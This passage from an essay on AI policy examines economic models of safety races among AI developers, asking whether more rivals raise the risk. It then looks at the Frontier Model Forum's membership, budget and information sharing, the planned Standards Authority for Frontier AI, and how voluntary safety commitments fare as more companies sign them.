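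When the prize is three times the value each developer keeps anyway, the hurdle in the alternative version is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each added developer makes the others race slightly less hard, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to gain. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

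Extending the formula to twelve developers gives a hurdle of about 4.9%. Each developer would then spend about 11% of its computing power on research, the same share as each of two developers in the main version, but the total probability of catastrophe would be about 95%. If the formula holds that far, each of twelve developers would show more restraint than each of three, but the total risk would be higher. An increase in risk as the number of developers grows is therefore not in itself evidence that restraint has failed.

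Entry since 2020 supports both assumptions about a newcomer's resources. xAI, which bought its own chips, resembles the entrant in Gan's model. But developers also compete for the same scarce chips, electricity and experienced staff. The industry may therefore resemble a fixed pool of resources over a year or two, while over a longer period investors can pay for more factories and power stations.

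Newcomers do not start at a disadvantage in either Armstrong's model or Gan's. Armstrong's teams all draw their capabilities from the same range, and Gan's developers all begin the takeoff together with equal computing power. In reality, most developers that entered after 2020 started behind the leaders and stayed there.

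## AI race models in which the number of rivals matters less

In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), the second competitor creates the danger, and further competitors often reduce it. Polborn reached nearly the opposite result about a year later in the fixed-pool model he wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In several other models, too, the number of rivals matters less than how well developers can see one another or how much a small lead is worth.

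### The most reckless player sets the danger

In Polborn's model, N players each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, for instance on what an AI system may do without a person's approval. Call this choice x. A higher x makes the technology stronger, but above some unknown level the technology causes a catastrophe that strikes every player. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

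x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)

The number α measures how much strength affects the chance of winning. If one of two players has twice the other's x, it wins two times in three when α is 1 and eight times in nine when α is 3.

The winner gets π, the losers get 0 and everyone gets −1 in a catastrophe, so π is the size of the prize relative to the harm from catastrophe. In the earlier example with payoffs of 100, −100 and −900, winning is 200 better than losing and catastrophe is 800 worse, so π is 200/800, or 0.25. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first said he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of 0. He later agreed to go ahead if the odds of disaster were below about three in a million.

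A player whose x is below the highest can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger, which the highest x determines, and doing so raises its chance of winning. It will therefore loosen them until it catches up, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x, even if some want the prize much more than others. The player that values the prize most determines how high that x is, because it has the strongest reason to go further.

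Every player removing all restrictions is always an equilibrium, since no player can reduce the danger by holding back alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which players would reach if they moved one after another. He assumes they can coordinate on it without difficulty, so the model leaves out any coordination problems that a dozen players might have but two would not.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that players match one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on races in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants were more likely to choose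 unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they were behind. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum of 60% as at 90%. But these patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the researchers' planned hypotheses had failed, the setback affected only the player who took the risk, and every race had two players.

### From one player to two, and from two to twelve

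Polborn shows that players can hold at a given x only if

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε(x)

Here ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1%. The left side measures the pressure to loosen restrictions. It is zero when there is only one player, because that player has no rival to take the prize from.

In races with more than two players, adding rivals has two opposing effects on a player's incentive to take risks. A small gain in strength improves a player's chance of winning by less when there are many rivals. But a player with many rivals also has less to lose from a catastrophe, because its expected share of the prize is smaller. This second effect is weak when the prize is small, since being wiped out is equally bad for a player however many others die with it.

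Polborn proves that two players are the worst case if the prize π is at most 1. The table shows the results of putting larger prizes into his condition, a calculation that is not in his paper. The table leaves out α, which multiplies every entry equally.

| Players | Pressure, π = 0.1 | Pressure, π = 1 | Pressure, π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.513 |
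| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.536 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.119 | 0.521 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.071 | 0.417 |

When the prize is a tenth of the loss, each player after the second lowers the pressure. When the prize is ten times the loss, the pressure rises until there are four players and then falls slowly, so that twelve players are under the same pressure as two. Going from N players to N + 1 raises the pressure only if π, the ratio of the prize to the loss, is above N² − N − 1. A third player adds pressure if π is above 1, a fourth if it is above 5, and a twelfth only if it is above 109.

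A player with a π of 10 would rather accept a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of winning than lose for certain. This seems absurd if losing means a smaller business, but less so if the player thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as the catastrophe.

Polborn's condition covers only small changes in a player's technology, which matters when there are many players. In his worked example, the risk rises in proportion to x. With π at 0.1 and α at 30, his formula puts the chance of catastrophe at 42% with two players and 18.5% with twelve. But if one of the twelve made its technology 10% stronger, its chance of winning would rise from 8% to 61%, while the risk would rise only to 20.4%. Even with such a small prize, the change is worth it for that player, so 18.5% cannot be an equilibrium. Polborn also gives an exact condition that rules out changes of any size. He does not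 apply it to this example, but doing so gives about 34% for twelve players. Twelve are still safer than two, but by much less than his formula implies.

The calculations also assume that the newcomer wants the prize no more than the others do. If two players each have a π of 0.1, adding a third with the same π lowers the pressure by about a tenth, but adding a third with a π of 1 raises it sevenfold, because the player who wants the prize most sets the level for all. Each entrant makes it more likely that the group includes such a player, as Oye argued about large groups of countries. Polborn therefore gives a reason to worry less about the number of developers and more about who they are.

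### Stopping where rivals can see it

Polborn's players choose once, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms advance the technology continuously and each decides when to stop for good. A firm that stops still profits from what it has already built, but it loses some of those profits to a rival that continues.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, because each can count on the other to stop too. The limit is the point where the extra profit from further development is no longer worth the extra risk to a firm, even on the optimistic assumption that its rival stays at its current level forever.

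In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each extra unit of technology grows the whole market at a rate of 0.3 and also helps a firm take customers from its rival. When two firms are level, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2, rises as the technology advances, and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. A footnote extends the ceiling to any number of firms but gives no figures. The next table gives them for this example, with the market split among N equal firms.

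| Firms | Growth rate of a firm's profit | Ceiling (units of technology) | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 12 | 1.22 | 4.5 | 92% |

The second firm raises the ceiling by 2.5 units, and the next ten together raise it by one. A firm that advances takes customers from its rivals. If all firms start with equal market shares, a firm with one rival can win the other half of the market, and a firm with eleven rivals can win eleven-twelfths, which is less than twice as much. The high chances of disaster come from the hazard assumed in the example and are not forecasts.

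### Late news and rivals that may never stop

A firm that stops loses customers and remains in danger until its rival notices. If the rival takes long enough to notice, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there may still be others in which they stop. If firms notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each waits for the other to stop first, so they go past the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the detection lag.

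In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a disaster occurs after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection lag is more than 15 units. With these numbers, slow detection alone would therefore rarely prevent restraint.

Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that the other will never stop, whatever happens, and call the chance that the rival is willing to stop "trust". With an average detection lag of two units, the example's formulas give three zones.

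- If trust is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If trust is between 9% and 17%, willing firms may stop together at once, or they may race for ever. Which happens depends on what they expect of each other, as in an assurance game.
- If trust is above 17%, a willing firm would rather stop alone than race for ever, because its rival is likely enough to follow. Two willing firms can still both race for ever, but at 50% trust the chance of this is at most about 4%.

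These thresholds are low because the example makes safety very valuable. A firm that stops alongside its rival can expect more than eight times the profit it would expect from racing.

Faster detection can prevent two firms from agreeing to stop, unless it is very fast. At about 8% trust, they can agree to stop together if the average detection lag is somewhat above 2.3 units. If the lag is shorter, each firm does better by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Agreement becomes possible again only when the lag is below about 0.6 units, because a firm that stops first then doesn't have to wait long for its rival to follow.

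Fudenberg and Koh prove these results about trust for two firms only. The number of firms probably matters more here than it does for the ceiling, though this is an inference that their paper does not make. As in the earlier example of nine rivals, the result depends on the chance that every rival is willing to stop, which falls as rivals are added. Suppose this chance must reach 17% regardless of the number of firms, and that rivals decide independently. With two firms, each needs only 17% trust in its rival. With four firms, each needs 56% trust in each rival, and with twelve, 85%.

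Fudenberg and Koh also assume that developers who stop cannot restart, so their results do not cover temporary pauses, which developers would have to keep extending while watching for cheating.

### Releasing too early or waiting for others

Competition can also delay the release of a new AI system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it privately and decide later. Private tests give only a rough idea of the product's safety, but a release shows everyone whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market. The firm pays for only part of the harm an unsafe product does to society.

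Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. If private tests were perfect, an early release would reveal nothing new, and the two firms together would earn more by waiting. Both may still release early, each trying to win the larger market share. This is more likely when the two products have similar flaws, as they may if both firms build on the same methods. Releasing first is an advantage only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because otherwise there is no rival to take customers from.

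Similar flaws can also have the opposite effect, so that too few firms release early. If private tests are poor, a rival's release is the best available test of a firm's own product, so each firm waits for the other to go first. When the chance that a product is unsafe is low, the firms release too early. As that chance rises, they release too rarely, and eventually not at all in the first period, which would also maximise their joint profit.

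"Too rarely" here means too rarely for the firms. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually better off if both wait. They also show when liability would make the firms' joint interest match society's. For example, if a firm pays for 20% of the damage, others bear four times as much as it does, so the interests match if customers also gain four times as much as the firm earns, although each firm still wants to be first.

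With more rivals, a firm would have more releases to learn from, but also more competitors that might get ahead of it. Choi and colleagues study only two firms, so their model does not show which effect would be larger. A firm can also learn from a rival's release only if the harm it causes is survivable and reversible.

### What a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that rule in a race between two states. With a lead of Δ in the same score, a state wins with probability

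e^(mΔ) / (1 + e^(mΔ))

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The decisiveness m measures how much a lead counts. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30. Armstrong and colleagues' rule corresponds to an infinite m.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. If m is close to 0, neither state cuts safety, and this should hold for any number of states. On this view, the number of frontier developers matters little as long as luck decides most of the race. The lead among the top three developers changed hands several times in 2026, which suggests that a small commercial lead was not decisive then. Such a lead could become decisive if a developer's best model speeds up work on its next one.

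Decisiveness also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles and rushed to build their own, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. By contrast, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was a close second, which set off the space race.

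Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, caution falls by up to 45% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's.

### Why the models disagree

The table includes the models from the previous section. The effect it lists for having more than two players in Fudenberg and Koh's model applies only if firms immediately see when another firm stops.

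| Model | What a new rival adds | Who causes the hazard | What players observe | From one to two | From two to many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A random draw of capability | The winner | Nobody's capability, their own or everyone's | More danger | Usually more danger, but less in some races where teams know only their own capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A further division of fixed resources | The firm that builds AGI | Nothing before they choose | More danger | More danger |
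| Gan | New computing power | Every developer | Rivals' pace, in equilibrium | The hurdle for a month's delay rises from 0.25% to 5% | More danger, levelling off at about four |
| Polborn | Another contender for the prize | The most reckless player | Nothing before they choose | Pressure appears | Less pressure if the prize is small, more at first if it is large |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Another firm at the frontier | The most advanced technology | Rivals' stops, at once or late | A higher ceiling | A ceiling still exists |
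| Choi and colleagues | A product with similar flaws | Every firm with an unsafe product | Whether released products are safe | Release too early or too rarely | Not modelled |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Not modelled | The winner, or both states | No capabilities, their own or both | Not modelled | Not modelled |

Armstrong and Polborn disagree largely because their models differ on when a player's carelessness can do harm. In Armstrong's model it matters only if that team wins, so each team has less to lose from cutting safety when there are more teams. In Polborn's model the most reckless player endangers everyone whether it wins or not, so a new rival barely changes the expected harm from recklessness but makes recklessness less likely to succeed. Gan's two versions differ in a similar way. In one, each developer's share of the danger shrinks as others enter, while in the other it stays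 the same.

The effect of adding players also depends on how much players hate losing. Dividing Armstrong's enmity by one minus enmity gives Polborn's π. An enmity of 0.5 becomes a π of 1, at which a third player adds no pressure. An enmity of 0.91 becomes a π of about 10, at which pressure rises until there are four players. If losing is exactly as bad as disaster, π has no upper limit and every new player adds pressure, even in Polborn's model. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe, as some people think of the race between the United States and China, should therefore expect additional players to do more harm than someone who fears only lost business.

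Among the models in the table, only the one in Fudenberg and Koh's footnote has more than two firms that watch one another and respond as the race goes on.

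## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority

In most of these race models, a developer learns about its rivals only from what they release, but the leading American developers also have a private channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If cooperation gets harder as a group grows, the history of these two bodies should show some sign of it.

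### Who can join the Forum

The joint founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023) invited other developers of frontier models to take part. The founders defined frontier models as models more capable than any that existed, which, read literally, would have admitted only a developer about to surpass every existing model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now gives a looser definition for membership purposes, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Many developers would meet this definition. Zhipu's GLM-5, for instance, was seven points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in early 2026, so it probably outperformed every model that was a year old by then.

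According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research and testing. They must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to helping pay for its safety work for at least three years. They must show that they review the safety of their models and that a review can delay or suspend a model's deployment. This last condition is the closest the admission rules come to requiring restraint, but a company can meet it without ever having delayed a deployment.

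The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026, the same six as two years earlier. Four of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) were among the 12 developers that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Those four had trained 21 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, and every developer that has set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index is a Forum member. The other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were not on the list and matter more as suppliers to, and investors in, other developers.

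xAI, Mistral, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers are outside. The membership page doesn't mention nationality, and it lists neither applications nor refusals, so it isn't clear whether any of these companies tried to join. Futurism pointed out in 2023 that Meta and the newly launched xAI were missing. Meta joined ten months after the founding, and xAI had not joined by June 2026. Yet xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices, such as its methods for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A developer can therefore adopt the Forum's published advice without paying fees or sharing information of its own.

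### Board and budget

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues, and its members' fees fund it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board with one representative from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the six representatives' job titles, and four of them contain the word "policy" or "affairs". These people probably don't decide when to begin a training run. In its founding text, the Forum also promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the annual report doesn't list one.

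The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member in the second year. Anthropic alone was taking in about $10 billion a year. The Forum spent between 55% and 61% of its budget on programmes in those two years, and most of the rest on administration. An organisation of that size can hold workshops and write reports, but it couldn't test every member's models.

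### Publications and grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page gives the date of everything the Forum has issued. Its issue briefs are short papers on a single subject, and its technical reports are longer.

| Year | Members | Issue briefs | Technical reports and research updates | Public comments and testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from July | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4, then 6 from May | 7 | 0 | 2 |
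| 2025 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2026, to September | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The first two briefs explained what red-teaming is and how to measure training compute. Later ones dealt with harder questions, such as what a developer should do when a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this work concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. According to the annual report, a brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus in the industry on when a model's knowledge of biology may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another proposes that developers publish some results of biological safety tests, show others only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private.

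Publications like these can help developers coordinate without a formal agreement. A shared threshold makes developers' promises easier to compare, which would help in an assurance game. But the briefs are advice, and members can apply them differently or ignore them. Each developer must also still decide whether to hold back a release, which is the hardest question, because a threshold that "may" call for stronger safeguards doesn't require anyone to do so.

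The Forum also helps run the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants that started in late 2023. The Forum's four founding members, three foundations and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus experiments. SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, has made it available to regulators, academics and developers' safety teams. In Olson's terms, the test is an inclusive good, because Mistral or Alibaba could use it without leaving less for OpenAI.

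Whether the Forum is a lobby depends on what counts as lobbying. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, Confino (2023) called the newly founded Forum possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told a US House committee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policies. But in the same testimony he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on competition law. By then the Forum had also sent American officials five sets of comments.

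### What members tell one another

The founders promised in 2023 to set up a secure way to share information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. In March 2025, all six members signed an agreement that covers only themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement lets members share three categories of information.

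| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help make weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own |

None of the categories covers training schedules, release dates, the size of training runs or decisions to pause. The agreement is voluntary, so members choose what to pass on. It also does not shorten the detection lag that weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because members would find out in the same ways as anyone else that a rival had broken a promise to go slower.

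The third category could still affect releases. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms with similar products learn about a shared flaw only when one of them releases its product. If a member warned the others that its new AI model was good at designing toxins, they could check their own models before release and might delay them.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, and that the information had helped them protect their models. Members had also used the agreement to prepare guidance on how models should respond to questions whose answers could help either research or an attack. The update gave no figures and no example of a changed or delayed release. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much each member shares or whether some mostly receive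 information and contribute little.

The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside it, "starting with other frontier AI companies". That would extend the benefits to developers such as xAI without giving them a seat on the board. The update doesn't list the companies. In June 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still described an agreement among member firms with the same three categories.

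Governments are mostly outside the arrangement too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats voluntary sharing and incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that confusing them could produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. The distinction is reasonable, since a company may tell its peers more if it knows a regulator won't receive the same message. The separation also means the Forum's channel puts no outside pressure on a careless member.

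### Sharing information against outsiders

In early 2026 members began using the Forum to fight distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. The companies call it adversarial distillation when it breaks the terms of service of the better model's owner. On 12 February OpenAI complained about it in a letter to a congressional committee, and Google described it in a report on security threats. On 23 February Anthropic published an article on detecting it, and the Forum issued a brief on it.

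In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. A developer copying a model may spread its questions over many accounts and several providers, so companies that share information can spot patterns that one company alone would miss.

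In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that distillation is a danger to public security. A model trained on another model's answers can acquire that model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their development, and state-linked hackers could then use the resulting models against the United States. If the copier publishes the new model's weights, anyone can misuse it without worrying that the original developer will cut off access.

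The companies also have a financial motive. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes Chinese models as cheaper to run and increasingly popular with Western businesses, which limits what American developers can charge. It adds that OpenAI had warned the US government about lost revenue across the industry. Both motives lead to the same action, so the case can't show which one matters more to the companies. It shows that cooperation comes easily when it protects members from outsiders. Each member benefits from the others' reports and none has to slow down, which makes this a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. A better test of the Forum as a means of restraint would be a case where sharing information set the sharer back, such as a warning that delayed a member's own model.

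If the effort against distillation succeeds, it will probably leave fewer developers close behind the leaders. If restraint is harder with more developers, as some argue, the remaining ones would find it easier to hold back. But the effort also gives Chinese developers a reason to see the Forum as a rival alliance. A Chinese company that joined would belong to a body whose director had told Congress that copying by foreign rivals threatens the United States.

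### The effect of two more members

Little in the Forum's record suggests that growing from four members to six weakened it. Of its 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates, two appeared in the ten months before Amazon and Meta joined and 22 in the 28 months after, about four times the earlier rate. All six members also signed the information-sharing agreement after the expansion.

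Most of that increase probably has other causes. A new organisation needs time to start work, and the Forum did not announce its executive director until October 2023. Its revenue then grew by half between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Members also had more to write about as capabilities increased. The talks that led to the information-sharing agreement seem to have begun before Amazon and Meta joined, so the four founders might have reached a similar agreement without them, perhaps sooner.

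The Forum narrowed its aims while it still had four members. The founding announcement listed four aims, the last of which was to help use AI on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer. By May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's home page, which still listed only the four founders, gave three aims and a focus on risks to public safety and national security. The published aims didn't include a limit on speed before or after the Forum expanded, so the expansion can't explain its absence.

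The comparison is also a weak test of the argument about numbers, because the Forum chose its new members. When it announced the two additions, it said each had been required to show a record of building safety measures into its development process. A group that admits only companies willing to meet its conditions can grow without becoming much harder to run. The field has no such entry conditions, and it grew faster than the Forum did. At the end of 2023, two of the three developers above 10^25 FLOP belonged to the Forum, but by mid-2025 only four of the 12 did. The Forum may have avoided the difficulties of a large group by leaving out most of the newcomers.

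### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American AI standards body, which could be either a public-private partnership or a regulator run by the industry. His example was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting about such a body since July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

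Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. On 24 September, its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. How it would enforce any of this was not settled.

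Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* adds that the companies wanted to turn their existing safety promises into specific, testable standards. They were still discussing whether the body would only write standards or also test models. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, about the chief executive job.

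The plan is more ambitious than anything the Forum has done. A promise to test a model before releasing it is hard to check if each developer decides what counts as a test. With one standard and independent auditors, a developer could have good reason to believe that its rivals were testing as carefully as it was. That confidence is most of what developers need to cooperate in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the Authority would also need penalties. Standards for testing before release wouldn't limit training, or what a company does with a model it keeps for its own use.

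FINRA's powers come from American law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A body without government backing could expel a member, but the company could go on selling its models. It also couldn't make xAI or a Chinese developer join. According to Stan, the three companies wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal framework but said the main developers had to set up a standards body even if the government didn't support one, etnet reported.

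### Why three companies and not six

In June, Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels for sharing information would be faster than setting up new institutions. A month later, half of the Forum's members were discussing a new institution. Meserole was talking about sharing information, not setting standards, and the two bodies could work side by side. Still, the founders could have given the job of setting standards to the Forum.

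They probably had several reasons not to. The Forum's board has one representative per member, so a strict testing standard would have needed support from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which have different businesses to protect. The Forum was built to publish advice and share secrets, and its budget is small for a body that might test frontier models. A new body can also recruit a well-known head and present itself as independent of the companies, which a business league can't easily do. And the three companies had already worked together against distillation that spring.

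The size of the founding group fits the theory that small groups agree more easily on demanding rules. Every record on Epoch's Capabilities Index up to September 2026 had come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so a common standard among them would cover the developers most likely to build the most capable models. Two other explanations fit equally well. One is that the danger seemed greater in September 2026 than in 2023, and The Straits Times connected the plan with growing fears about AI. The other is that three was only a starting point. The companies' first choice was a body with federal backing, which could have covered every American developer, and FINRA has thousands of members. If the Standards Authority later admits Meta or xAI, it will be a better test than the Forum of how group size affects agreement, because its members would have to accept demanding rules.

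### Self-rule and entrenchment

Critics have objected to industry self-rule since the Forum began. Futurism called the Forum mostly symbolic in 2023, because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. In September 2026 Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, who had left Meta, was also a critic by then. He had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum in 2024, when he was the company's president of global affairs.

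The companies partly agree. They asked for federal oversight and say they are acting alone because it did not arrive. According to Prothom Alo, people involved in the plan also doubted that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the money and expertise to test the most advanced models. Altman added that the world should trust American AI companies to act responsibly. An outside auditor is supposed to make that trust unnecessary, so the argument for the Standards Authority is stronger without his appeal to it.

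Another complaint is that even standards that work well could entrench the largest developers. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the leading developers' safety campaign amounts to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The largest developers already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board committees. If lawmakers required these, smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to pay to add them. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

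Whether the rules would keep competitors out depends on what they require. The Virology Capabilities Test costs a newcomer little to use because the questions are already written. An audit by a certified firm might cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and so take a much bigger share of the small developer's budget. Rules that applied only to models near the frontier would spare most small developers, but not a company like Moonshot, which is near the frontier and has far less money than the leaders. The founders could answer part of the criticism by giving outsiders seats on the body that writes the standards. Competition law limits how far they can go in excluding competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation on safety, and three market leaders writing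 rules for everyone else are an obvious target for that scrutiny.

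## What happened to voluntary commitments as more companies signed

Only three companies are planning the Standards Authority. Since 2023, governments have collected safety promises from much larger groups of AI developers, some of which later grew. If having more developers makes restraint harder, we would expect the larger groups to have promised less or kept their promises less well.

### Breadth and depth

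A high rate of compliance means little if members of an agreement promised only what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though states rarely punish violations, and had concluded that future treaties would also need little enforcement.

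Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

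Downs and colleagues defined the depth of an agreement as how far its members must depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The larger the cut, the more a country gains by cheating, and this gain rises faster than the benefit of the agreement. Deeper cuts therefore need longer punishments. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

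The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues present mostly fits their model. Polluters made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying gases before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. When governments deepened world trade rules in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for an offender to block penalties. The naval powers of the 1920s agreed to real limits on their fleets without any means of enforcing them, and several cheated. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. The START treaty is a partial exception, since it cut American and Soviet warheads by 40% without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that it required as much restraint as it appeared to, because the political system that had built the Soviet arsenal was gone.

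Their argument was about enforcement, but it also applies to the number of members if every member has to accept the same rule. Suppose that five companies would accept at most 12, 10, 8, 3 and 1 weeks of testing before each release. A rule for the first company alone can require 12 weeks. A rule for the first three can require 8 weeks each, or 24 in total, but a rule for all five can require only one week each, or 5 in total. All five would probably comply with the one-week rule. In a 1998 follow-up, the same three political scientists argued that an agreement usually ends up deeper if it starts with the keenest states and admits others later.

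### Six agreements compared

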